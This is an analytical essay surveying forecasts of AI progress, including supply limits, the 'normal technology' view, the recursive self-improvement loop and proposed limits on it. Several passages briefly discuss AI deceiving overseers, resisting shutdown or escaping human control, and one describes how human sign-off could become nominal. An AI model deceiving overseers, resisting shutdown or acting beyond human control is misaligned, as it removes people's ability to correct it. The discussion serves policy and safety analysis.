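Patel has emphasized models' inability to learn on the job more than any other gap. Training sets a model's parameters, which then stay fixed in ordinary use. The model can keep notes and reread them, but after six months in an office it has not absorbed the work as a new employee would. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel still maintains that missing learning abilities make models less productive, and calls it "totally wrong" to think a system like GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work. Yet Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. These views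 are compatible, because the gap could be real now and still close soon.

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, went further in a September 2025 interview and called large language models a dead end, because they learn to imitate what people write instead of learning from the consequences of their own actions. The criticism was striking because his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* is a favourite of people who believe in scaling. In it, Sutton argues that general methods that use more computing power beat methods built on human knowledge. He counts training on human text among the methods built on human knowledge.

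A related complaint is that models generalise badly, meaning they cope poorly with situations unlike those they trained on. Sutskever told Patel that models generalise "dramatically worse than people". Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who left Meta to found the company AMI Labs, said in Seoul in October that a teenager learns to drive with a few hours of practice, yet nobody has built a car that can drive itself everywhere. According to IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), he explained that language models learn to predict what comes next, which works well in programming and mathematics because the sequences there are predictable, but that most of what happens in the physical world is not predictable.

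In a November interview covered by IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), LeCun estimated that nearly all the public text on the internet comes to between 20 and 30 trillion tokens. At three bytes each, 30 trillion tokens make 90 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and receives about two megabytes a second through the optic nerve, for a total of 115 terabytes. By this estimate, a small child has taken in about as much raw data through the eyes as the largest language models get from text. LeCun concludes that text alone will never produce human-level AI.

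The arithmetic is correct, but bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn. Most of what a child sees in one second is nearly identical to the second before. People who are blind from birth get almost none of this data, and they grow up just as intelligent. Developers also no longer train frontier models on text alone, so the conclusion could be true without implying much about the next generation. The teenager is better evidence, because people plainly learn much more about driving from much less data.

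LeCun's alternative is a "world model", a system that learns to predict what its actions will do in the physical world. A study that he and Randall Balestriero put online on 29 October offers some support. According to Cadot (2026), in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM*, the study reports that a small model with the right training data forms a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size. That would mean the choice of training data matters more than size, at least on the study's measure, but it wouldn't show that the small model can do more useful work.

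The last claimed gap is judgement about which problems are worth solving. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) describes ten days in November in which AI systems helped to produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis and several other major results. Human researchers still set the agenda, supplied the initial strategies and had to interpret the results. IT之家 reports that Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind has argued that language models cannot replace human genius because they cannot make the creative leap.

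This gap in judgement follows from how reinforcement learning works. Lean can check whether a model's proof is correct, but no program can determine whether the theorem was worth proving, and human experts may disagree about that for decades. Enormous progress is still possible despite this gap, which leads more directly to human-directed automation than to a stall.

### How the critics' predictions have turned out

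Some of the critics' specific predictions have failed. In January 2022 LeCun said that no language model, however powerful, would learn from text that an object resting on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Models were correctly answering questions about such situations within about a year.

LeCun also presented a mathematical argument in talks in 2023. Suppose each token a model writes has a probability *e* of introducing an error that can't be corrected. The chance that an answer of *n* tokens is correct is then (1 − *e*)^*n*, which shrinks exponentially as the answer gets longer. If *e* is one in a thousand, an answer of 1,000 tokens has a 37% chance of being correct, and one of 10,000 tokens has a chance of about 1 in 22,000. On this reasoning, long pieces of work should be nearly impossible. But models now complete software tasks that take a person 16 hours or more. The formula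 assumes that errors can't be corrected, whereas a model can notice a mistake, or run a test that exposes it, and go back.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and probably the industry's best-known critic, published an essay called *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in March 2022, a year before GPT-4. That year he also offered Elon Musk a bet, naming five things AI would not be able to do in 2029. One was turning arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form a computer can check. AI now writes checkable proofs of theorems that nobody had proved before, so Marcus looks likely to lose that item years early. But he would still win the bet if AI managed only two of the five, and another was working as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen.

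Marcus's predictions about business have been more accurate. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) recalls warning in August 2023 that companies using similar techniques and data would be unable to keep a technical lead, and that price wars would make it hard to profit. Competition has intensified and prices have fallen. But prices can also fall because the product has become cheaper to make, so falling prices alone don't show that the business is failing.

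In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago even sceptical colleagues would have agreed to panic once AI solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous maths problems, each with a million-dollar reward. Now that AI has solved one, some of them say that they always expected it and name a new feat to wait for. Aaronson has lost patience with this and calls it a "neverending shell game".

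The complaint is fair to people who do that, but it doesn't settle whether a limit exists, because a critic can be wrong about where a method stops and still be right that it stops somewhere. The failed predictions do suggest giving less weight to claims that a language model will *never* do some particular thing. Sutton's objection has held up better, partly because it concerns how models learn, and exam results are weak evidence about that. For the same reason, it is harder to prove wrong.

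### Why the inputs cannot keep growing

The argument from supplies is independent of any view about what AI can learn. The computing power used to train frontier models has grown about fourfold a year. At that rate it grows a thousandfold in five years and a millionfold in ten, and no physical resource can keep growing that fast for long.

The problem is clearest in the cost of development. The price of a given amount of computing power falls by perhaps a quarter each year, so fourfold growth in computing power means roughly threefold growth in spending. Marcus cites a report that the Claude 5.5 family cost $10 billion to develop. If the cost of a leading family of models tripled each year from 2026, it would reach $90 billion in 2028 and $810 billion in 2030. The 2030 figure is more than Goldman Sachs expected the five highest-spending American companies to invest in everything over 2025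 and 2026 combined. By 2034 the cost would be $66 trillion, about twice what the American economy now produces in a year.

Electricity and chips have the same problem, with longer delays. A one-gigawatt training site whose power demand doubled every year would need 16 gigawatts after four years, about the output of 16 large nuclear reactors. Power stations, grid connections and chip factories all take years to build. Local opposition can also block construction. Constantin reports that in early November, American voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

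Researchers tend to put the limit around 2030 because much of the growth so far has come from diverting existing resources. AI companies could take chip-making capacity from other products, spare power from the grid and cash from profitable technology firms. Once they have taken most of these, they must wait for the world to build more. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) concluded that training compute could probably keep growing fourfold a year until the end of the decade, allowing a training run about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's, and that electricity and chips were the tightest limits.

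Growth in computing power will probably slow rather than stop. If computing power grew by half each year instead of quadrupling, the next thousandfold increase would take 17 years instead of five. If computing power has driven most of AI's progress, that progress would slow by a similar amount unless better algorithms made up the difference.

Money could run out well before 2030 if investors lose confidence. LeCun warned in June of a "big bubble explosion" unless AI companies raise their prices, according to Constantin (2026), in *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble*. LeCun was raising $1 billion for a rival approach at the time. The AI100 panel concluded that "AI is not yet paying its way". In August 2024, a policy researcher's essay, *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared* (Leicht, 2024), observed that investors were already asking where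 the profits were. Investors have continued to fund AI for more than two years since then.

Leicht also expected any plateau to be temporary, whether it came from a shortage of money or the limits of present methods. Computing power would meanwhile keep getting cheaper, because other industries want it too. Anyone who found a better method or persuaded investors to come back could then use all the cheap computing power at once, and progress might be explosive.

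### Erdil's forecast of 2040

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, combines parts of both arguments in a more moderate forecast. In a November 2026 discussion with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which published the *AI 2027* scenario, Erdil gave even odds that full automation would arrive by 2040 (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*).

Erdil's main disagreement with Kokotajlo is over the "software-only singularity". In this scenario, computing power and the supply of real data stay fixed. AI systems find ways to use that computing power more efficiently for AI research, which produces better AI systems, which find further efficiencies. If the loop runs long enough before it stops, it might produce ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thinks there is too little evidence to justify much confidence in this scenario, and gives it a 10–20% chance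 over the next three years. Kokotajlo puts it above 50%.

This loop matters because it is the main way around the limit on supplies. If it works, AI companies could reach full autonomy with the chips they already have. Otherwise, progress depends on chips, data and experiments in the outside world, which accumulate only as fast as people can build the facilities for them.

Patel reports that Erdil puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029, one that yields AI better than any human expert, at about 20%. If such an explosion would also bring full automation, Erdil's forecast gives full automation roughly ten percentage points of probability a year until 2029, and then fewer than three points a year until 2040. One would expect this pattern from somebody who thinks the present burst of progress might lead to full automation but will probably end before it does.

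Erdil's forecast has also changed. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* records an earlier estimate of 30 to 35 years or more before AI drove very rapid economic growth, because the general ability to act as an agent might be a much harder problem than specialised intelligence. The two forecasts aren't strictly comparable, since growth and full automation are different milestones, but the change is still large. Erdil also co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, and so isn't a critic of automation as such.

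### The gains of 2026 and the test of 2028

The argument from methods can explain the gains of 2026, though mostly after the fact. The most dramatic gains came in mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. In *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, Marcus (2026) accepted in October that OpenAI's new system might be a real step towards general intelligence, but said it might equally combine Lean with artificial training data in a way that has "no generality whatsoever". OpenAI had disclosed too little about its methods or failure rate for outsiders to tell. The complaint is reasonable and the explanation fits the facts, but critics would deserve more credit for it if they had predicted that checkable work would include the Riemann hypothesis.

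For the argument from supplies, 2026 needs no special explanation. Spending was still rising steeply, so rapid progress was to be expected.

If the critics of present methods are right, AI in 2028 should still be much better at work whose results can be checked than at other work. Developers should still be building practice environments for each new kind of job. A model should be no better at a job after six months than in its first week, unless its developer has retrained it. A system that trained mostly on code and mathematics and then learned an unfamiliar, messy job by doing it would be strong evidence against their view.

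The supply limit is harder to test that soon, because a limit around 2030 allows two more years of rapid growth. The early signs would be spending on the largest training runs growing much less than threefold a year, finished data centres waiting for power, and AI companies raising prices because investors will no longer cover their losses. Improvement in the models themselves would slow later.

Some of Erdil's predictions can be checked even earlier. Erdil expects that by the end of 2027, AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, the largest online games shop, and control robots well enough to fold laundry at about human speed. Both results would fit easily with a median of 2040. If the AI folding the laundry is a large language model, they would be much harder to reconcile with LeCun's view that such models are a dead end, which Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*.

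## The view that people will stay in the process, by necessity or by choice

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think AI can become far more capable than it is now and still leave people in charge of most work. Their view doesn't depend on AI progress stalling for lack of methods or money. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI with electricity and the internet, so "normal" leaves room for enormous change. After GPT-5 disappointed many users, they warned in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that anyone who had moved towards their view because of the disappointment might not have understood it.

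Other people accept that AI might one day manage without us, and want companies or governments to prevent that.

### From invention to adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish three stages of technological change: invention, which produces new methods such as the language model; innovation, which turns methods into products; and adoption, in which people and firms decide to use the products. Each stage has its own limits on how fast it can go, and the economy changes only with adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect the transformation to take decades, even if invention is quick.

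In March 2026, Anthropic found a gap between what Claude could do and what people used it for, which is consistent with this view. AI companies fit the view badly. Claude took over most of Anthropic's coding in about fifteen months. Adoption faces far fewer obstacles when the inventors, the product team and the first customers all work for the same company. This counts against the view because automating the AI sector would do the most to speed up automation in other sectors.

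*Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) describes knowledge work as a sandwich in which people decide what to do, execute it and deliver the result, and AI compresses only the middle layer. Narayanan and Kapoor think the outer layers resist automation for reasons that more capable models won't remove. As AI takes over more of the execution, they expect controlling AI to become a growing part of everyone's job.

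For software, they name three bottlenecks: deciding and specifying what to build, checking the result and taking responsibility for it, and understanding the code and the business well enough to do the first two. On his blog, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) agrees that understanding is a bottleneck but finds that AI already helps with deciding and checking.

### Narayanan's chain

Anthropic's chart of September 2026, which had Claude leading about a quarter of the company's research and development, set off talk of an intelligence explosion. Narayanan replied with a chain of things that people were running together. Task delegation is not task automation, which is not process automation, which is not faster progress, which is not recursive self-improvement, which is not an intelligence explosion. (Recursive self-improvement is the loop in which AI builds better AI, and the explosion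 is what some people expect to follow.)

Even when AI does a task, someone still has to write the request and check the result. Narayanan cites software as a precedent. A year earlier, many people expected that once AI wrote nearly all the code, output would explode and engineers would become obsolete. AI has since come to write nearly all the code on many teams, which ship somewhat faster but still need engineers. It remains unclear whether users are better off.

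Narayanan argues that even if AI could do every task, it would not run the whole process. People can give AI any work they understand well enough to specify as a task, but "interstitial" work, which falls between the tasks and is hard to formalise, would remain. An example might be noticing that two teams have misunderstood each other. Narayanan predicts that automating 100% of the tasks in most cognitive jobs would cause no sudden break, because people would still have this work to do.

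An automated process might not produce faster progress either. Individual scientists have become more productive, but science as a whole has slowed down by most measures. Narayanan calls this the production-progress paradox and suspects AI makes it worse, since researchers who consult the same few models will tend to have the same ideas. But Narayanan thinks it is too early to tell whether this will hurt the AI companies.

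Faster AI progress does not become recursive self-improvement as long as people keep enough opportunities to intervene. Even if recursive self-improvement did happen, Narayanan expects bottlenecks in the outside world to keep it from leading automatically to superintelligence. Anthropic partly agrees, arguing that no amount of intelligence can reveal the effects of taking a drug for decades before those decades have passed.

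Narayanan is right that none of these steps logically implies the next, but each could still make the next much more likely. The steps also needn't come in order. METR, writing after Narayanan, judged that AI's help had probably already sped up progress at Anthropic, well before anyone automated the process.

*When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes observers who interpret the same facts differently. When people use AI tools in research, some observers see the start of a feedback loop and others see something mundane.

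### Amdahl's law

The idea of a human bottleneck has a standard formula, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl inspired in 1967. If AI makes a share *p* of a process *s* times faster and leaves the rest alone, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

*S* = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Suppose a project takes 100 days, and people need 5 of them to choose the goal and judge the result. If AI does the other 95 days of work instantly, the project takes 5 days, which is 20 times faster. If people need 10 days, it is only 10 times faster. Better AI cannot increase either speedup unless the human part gets shorter.

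| Share of the process that AI speeds up | Overall speed-up if AI is 10 times faster | Overall speed-up if AI is instantaneous |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

Amdahl's law supports the claim that there is a limit on how much a field can speed up while people keep a fixed part of the work, but it is a weak argument that progress will be gradual. A field that went 20 times faster would do two decades of work in a year, even with people still choosing every goal.

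AI may shrink that part by helping people decide and check, or enlarge it by giving them more to check. Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck and its staff now come up with far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue.

### What happened when AI sped up coding

Software is the best test so far. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (September 2026). Downloads didn't rise to match.

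These numbers fit Amdahl's formula if coding became 2.8 times faster and had previously taken about 36% of the time needed to get a release out. Even instantaneous coding would then raise releases by only 56%. The calculation is rough because the 180% is the top of a range and a release can be anything from a one-line fix to a year's work, so developers may have put more into each one. Extra features wouldn't explain the downloads, though, because those depend on how much new software people want, which faster coding doesn't change.

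Anthropic's figures also shrink as they get closer to measuring useful output. Its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. When it polled 130 research staff in March, their median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with AI as they would have without it. Anthropic suspects the true figure was somewhat lower.

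There is currently a gap between activity and results, but the evidence that it will last is weaker. Firms may need years to reorganise around code that is easy to produce, as Narayanan and Kapoor's own theory of adoption would predict, and releases could catch up once they do.

### Whether the last human tasks will stay human

Amdahl's law does not require the last 5% of the work to stay human. The pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026) writes in *AI is not a normal technology* that they have yet to hear any reason why AI could not learn a given human task, including managing other AIs. Companies could pay enough people to record themselves doing a task and train the next model on the recordings.

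Language models learned from examples to explain why a joke is funny, although nobody ever wrote down a procedure for doing so. A task can be very hard to specify and still be possible to learn by imitation, which is a serious problem for the idea of interstitial work. And if "interstitial" just means whatever AI can't do yet, the prediction that people will keep the interstitial work is true by definition.

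Anthropic has some evidence on one such skill, judging what to try next in research. It collected 129 moments from early 2026 when one of its researchers had gone off course, showed Claude models only the work up to that point, and asked them for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, compared each answer with what the researcher did. It rated the model's answer better 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025, and 64% of the time for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

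Anthropic chose moments where the researcher had done badly, so the model's 64% win rate doesn't show that it is the better researcher. On another 127 moments, where the researcher's next move was already strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. The trend still matters more than the win rate itself, because Narayanan's argument depends on this kind of judgement staying out of models' reach, and on this one test a few months of ordinary progress brought them closer to it.

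People moved to new work after earlier waves of automation, but they may not be able to do so with AI. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that people could move to mental work when machines took over physical work. It is much less clear what work they could move to if machines took over mental work too.

Accountability is more likely to stay with people. A client who loses money wants somebody to answer for it, and a more capable model is no easier to punish. But people are accountable because of laws and customs that they can change, and competition gives them a reason to. In the 100-day project, cutting the human part from 5 days to 4 originally saved 1% of the time. Once AI has made the other 95 days instantaneous, the same cut saves 20%. The more AI does, the more a company gains by dropping a human check, even if that check keeps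 the work safe.

Narayanan concedes much of this for AI research. *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work, but it applies the "normal technology" framework only until a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement. By September Narayanan was calling the human bottleneck good and essential for staying in control, and proposing that regulators concentrate on stopping the self-improvement loop from closing. This differs from claiming that the loop can't close. Jack Clark, who co-wrote *When AI builds itself*, thinks it probably will. *Import AI 455* (Clark, 2026) puts the chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at over 60%.

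If necessity won't keep people in AI research, somebody has to decide to keep them there. In *Steering AI Beyond Automation* (2026), the economist Gabriel Unger and Narayanan say they think such decisions are possible. They reject the assumption that AI has an internal logic leading to total automation, and want more research on systems that strengthen teams of people and AI. But better tools for these teams won't stop a rival from trying to do the research without people.

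### The limits on offer

Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, writes in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the company should not pursue fully autonomous self-improvement "unless and until it can be done safely". OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, from later in September, also makes any decision to proceed depend on human control and informed democratic choices. OpenAI went further on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people and would require AI companies to put safeguards in place before each step up, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

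OpenAI is building much of what the loop would need. By mid-August, its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every day of human work, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits as AI Research Accelerates*. The company wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028. TechRepublic describes it as working under human supervision, while Fortune (2026) describes a system that could set its own research questions with less human input. Both descriptions could be accurate, so a promise to keep people "in the loop" needs to define that phrase.

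Microsoft's draft code of conduct is more specific about how a model should behave. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026), the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept shutdown, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training but planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027. A code like this preserves people's power to intervene but doesn't ensure that they use it.

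The British government wants an international version. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Andy Burnham asks nations to agree that humans must always retain control over AI systems. He proposes four guardrails:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
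- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham hopes to turn these into a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. The announcement includes no means of enforcement, and countries could easily sign the principle while disagreeing about what control requires.

Adewumi and colleagues would make the limit permanent. One of their twelve arguments is that AI trained on human data picks up human faults, such as prejudice and deceit. People have not lost these faults over the generations, they argue, so AI can't be expected to lose them either. Human overseers have the same faults, so the argument is a better case for having someone check the AI than for expecting that person to be wise.

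### What would make a limit hold

A limit needs a trigger that outsiders can observe. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, an online critique, argues that the company's threshold lacks one. OpenAI refers to a fivefold acceleration sustained for several months, which might already fall within the error of today's measurements. The company gives "a superhuman research-scientist agent" as the leading indicator but doesn't name a test for it. The critique mainly recommends independent evaluation.

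Narayanan thinks a closed loop would be an easier target for regulators than computing power or superintelligence. Regulating it would also address the danger directly. But companies will probably close the loop gradually, and they could keep it formally open by having one employee approve everything unread. A useful rule would have to cover how much people understand and have time to check, as well as whether they sign off.

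Even a clear rule needs a way to catch cheats. Anthropic says it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. For that to work, several well-funded companies in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions and agree in advance on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who decides. Each would also need proof that the others had stopped, because a company that secretly continued could take the lead. Training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and they use general-purpose equipment.

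Anthropic points out that governments have built verification systems before, such as the one for the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, but these took decades. A single company could pause tomorrow, but that would mostly change who leads.

Voluntary norms look fragile in the meantime. Obsolete's *The AI race was already out of control* cites a report by The Information that OpenAI trained its Astra model with a technique AI companies had previously avoided, which makes models more capable but harder to understand. If the report is right, OpenAI broke the norm once doing so became useful enough. According to Clark's newsletter, about 1,337 employees have asked the US government to help them pace AI progress, which suggests they don't trust their employers to do it alone.

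Better safety methods would also help, because people could then specify what a company must demonstrate before going further. Britain's AI Security Institute found "significant limitations" in current methods and no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). OpenAI's condition that self-improvement must wait until it is safe would therefore rule out self-improvement today, if anyone enforced the condition. It will be hardest to uphold when the evidence is ambiguous and a competitor is close behind.

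### Job losses as the force behind a ban

Governments are unlikely to impose a costly limit, or keep it in place, without strong public support. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, who use "cultural plateau" to mean a lasting ban on dangerous AI research, hoped that AI accidents would create that support. In *Automation and Its Discontents*, Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred doubt that they will. Companies can dismiss a small accident as a glitch they can fix, and a huge one may come too late. A deceptive AI might cause no accidents until it was too powerful to stop.

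They propose relying on unemployment instead. Mass job losses are hard to explain away, and unions already know how to organise. Small businesses and employers' groups might join them if automation threatened their survival. Because workers in many countries would face the same threat, they could press their governments for an international ban.

For this to work, the losses have to come fast. If automation spreads slowly, many workers find other jobs, politicians calm the rest with small concessions, and people who fall behind blame themselves for not learning new skills. Sterri and Skjelbred conclude that supporters of a ban might, in the short run, want to speed up automation and oppose measures that soften its effects, such as universal basic income.

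They grant that this is ethically dubious, but argue that society already lets firms replace workers with machines, given due notice, whereas allowing accidents in order to frighten people is closer to terrorism. They also say the plan could backfire. More skilled people out of work could mean more people willing to misuse AI, and economic misery could bring authoritarian governments to power, which would make an international ban harder to reach. Nobody will trust a campaign against automation from people who helped to cause it, so one group would have to speed up automation while another organised the backlash, without the public knowing. Sterri and Skjelbred leave open whether that is feasible, and publishing the plan in a journal has probably made it harder to keep secret.

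The timing may be the weakest part of the argument, because dangerous systems could arrive before mass unemployment does. Sterri and Skjelbred answer that investors want profits, so companies must sell products that replace workers before they can afford to build anything more dangerous. This is partly convincing, but AI companies use their own systems first, and investors have so far funded enormous growth well before any mass layoffs. As of June 2026, the data still didn't show AI causing mass unemployment, according to Willison's summary of Narayanan and Kapoor.

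If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that adoption takes decades, the shock that Sterri and Skjelbred are counting on won't come. Most people would keep their jobs and have little reason to protest against AI research, which a few companies could continue to automate.

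## The view that no plateau short of full autonomy will last

Some forecasters agree that people still set the goals and judge the results in AI research, but expect that to end within a few years. They argue that AI could learn to do AI research without people before it takes over the rest of the economy, and that it would then soon produce systems that can do everything else. If they are right, human-directed automation is temporary and will end sooner the better it works.

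### The feedback loop

The argument describes a loop:

1. AI does part of the work of AI research, so a company can try more ideas each month.
2. Some of the ideas succeed, and the company's models can do more with the same computing power.
3. The company puts the better models to work on research, where the same chips now do the work of more researchers, or of better ones.
4. Those models try still more ideas, and the loop starts again.

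Each round also uses up some of the easy ideas, which makes the next improvement harder to find. The loop speeds up only if the extra research more than makes up for this. Forecasters describe this balance with a parameter, *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Software efficiency is how much AI work a given amount of computing power can do. Doubling cumulative research effort means doing as much research again as everyone has done to date.

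Suppose that AI does all the research and that computing power stays fixed. Each doubling of efficiency then doubles the speed of research. But to get the next doubling, total effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before. If the first takes six months, the next few look like this:

| *r* | Length of the first five doublings, in months | Total |
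|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6, 12, 24, 48, 96 | 15.5 years |
| 1 | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 2.5 years |
| 2 | 6, 4.2, 3, 2.1, 1.5 | 17 months |

When *r* is below 1, progress keeps slowing but never stops. When *r* is 2, the formula gives infinitely many doublings in less than 21 months. That is impossible, so at some point *r* must fall or software must reach the limit of what the chips can do. The argument holds if the loop runs for long enough before then.

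The example overstates the loop's strength, because research also needs experiments, and a fixed number of chips can run only so many. If labour and experiments matter equally, doubling labour alone raises research effort by only 41%, and *r* has to be above 2 for progress to accelerate. But more efficient software also reduces the computing power that some experiments need, so the real threshold is probably between 1 and 2.

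### The AI Futures Project's new dates

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, wrote the best-known scenario of this loop, in which AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence within a single year. When they published it, they considered 2027 the most likely year, but their median forecasts were somewhat later. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. Even so, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, moved the group's forecasts only slightly earlier.

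On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) sharply shortened their timelines in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development. Before this update, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given only a 50% chance of one arriving before 2029. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

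This milestone is less extreme than its name suggests. A company reaches it when it would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. That is close to Cotra's parity, so human researchers might still add a great deal.

The biggest influence on the new forecast was METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. Lifland and colleagues conclude that AI alone has sped up progress 1.7-fold (2^0.8 is about 1.7), which is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Their August model had given a speed-up that large less than a 4% chance by November, even on Kokotajlo's settings. They then estimated the date of the superhuman AI researcher in several ways:

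| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI carries out | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speed-up per point on Epoch AI's capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Use a simple model of the loop by the researcher Tom Davidson | 2027, if the loop works without more chips |
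| Run the group's full model, keeping only the runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The methods agree fairly well, but they rely on much of the same evidence. A lot of that evidence comes from one company over about a year, and it includes employees' impressions of their own productivity and Claude's grading of Claude's work.

The February 2027 prediction deserves the least weight. Lifland and colleagues got it by discarding nearly all of their model's runs and keeping the fast ones that matched what METR found. Their model had assigned a probability of less than 4% to what happened, so it may be wrong, and they discuss several ways it might be. The predicted date moves later when they also require the runs to match a slower speed-up in May.

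METR would not be surprised if the true acceleration were anywhere from 1.3-fold to 3-fold. If it were 1.3-fold and 80% of it were still due to AI, AI's contribution would be only about 1.2-fold, and the case for moving the dates so far would be much weaker.

### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the pace of AI progress may require far more than doubling research work. AI improves through better algorithms and more computing power. Suppose each contributes one unit of progress a year. If the contribution from computing power stays the same, algorithms must contribute three units for the total to double from two to four. Cotra's range for the required increase in algorithmic progress is about two to three times.

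Better algorithms come from researchers' labour and from experiments. If the two matter equally and the supply of experiments doesn't change, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, so going two to three times faster takes four to nine times the labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra estimates a factor of roughly ten, with a lot of uncertainty.

Anthropic's staff informally report about a twelvefold speed-up, compared with a median of fourfold in the company's March poll. Cotra pictures a tenfold speed-up as a researcher living through ten days for every day that passes in the outside world. Such a speed-up is worth much more than a team of ten, because ten people spend much of their time coordinating.

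In April, Cotra forecast parity in AI research around 2030, a couple of years after adequacy. At parity, a company would in effect have millions of researchers. By November, Cotra was pointing out that if the current acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. That extrapolation, though not a forecast, leaves little room for a two-year gap between adequacy and parity.

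### Why Patel changed his mind

Early in 2026, Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By 13 November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He also expected it to match the best experts in every field by 2030, and thought 2027 was plausible.

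Some of his evidence comes from inside the AI companies. At OpenAI, for example, the researchers who used AI most increased their use of coding agents from about $1,000 worth a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 worth a day by the end of August. The increase shows how much the researchers wanted to use the agents, but it doesn't measure how much they benefited from them.

AI's progress in mathematics influenced him more. In 2023, models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2024 they could barely solve problems from a high-school competition, and in 2025 they won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In 2026 they began solving famous open problems. Two years ago, Patel asked Anthropic's Dario Amodei why language models, which know so much about so many fields, never made discoveries by connecting ideas across them. They now do this routinely in mathematics.

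The philosopher Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematics. Patel answers that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability. He also thinks AI research needs it less than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand, and value a proof mostly for the ideas it leads to, whereas an AI company mainly wants a method that improves its models, whether or not anyone understands why. A lot of progress in AI has come from persistence and combining existing ideas. Patel's friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks people could have invented the transformer two years earlier.

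### Will judgement arrive like everything else?

People who hold this view tend to see research judgement as the next in a long line of abilities that critics said AI lacked until it acquired them. After enough such cases, it seems reasonable to expect AI to acquire this one too.

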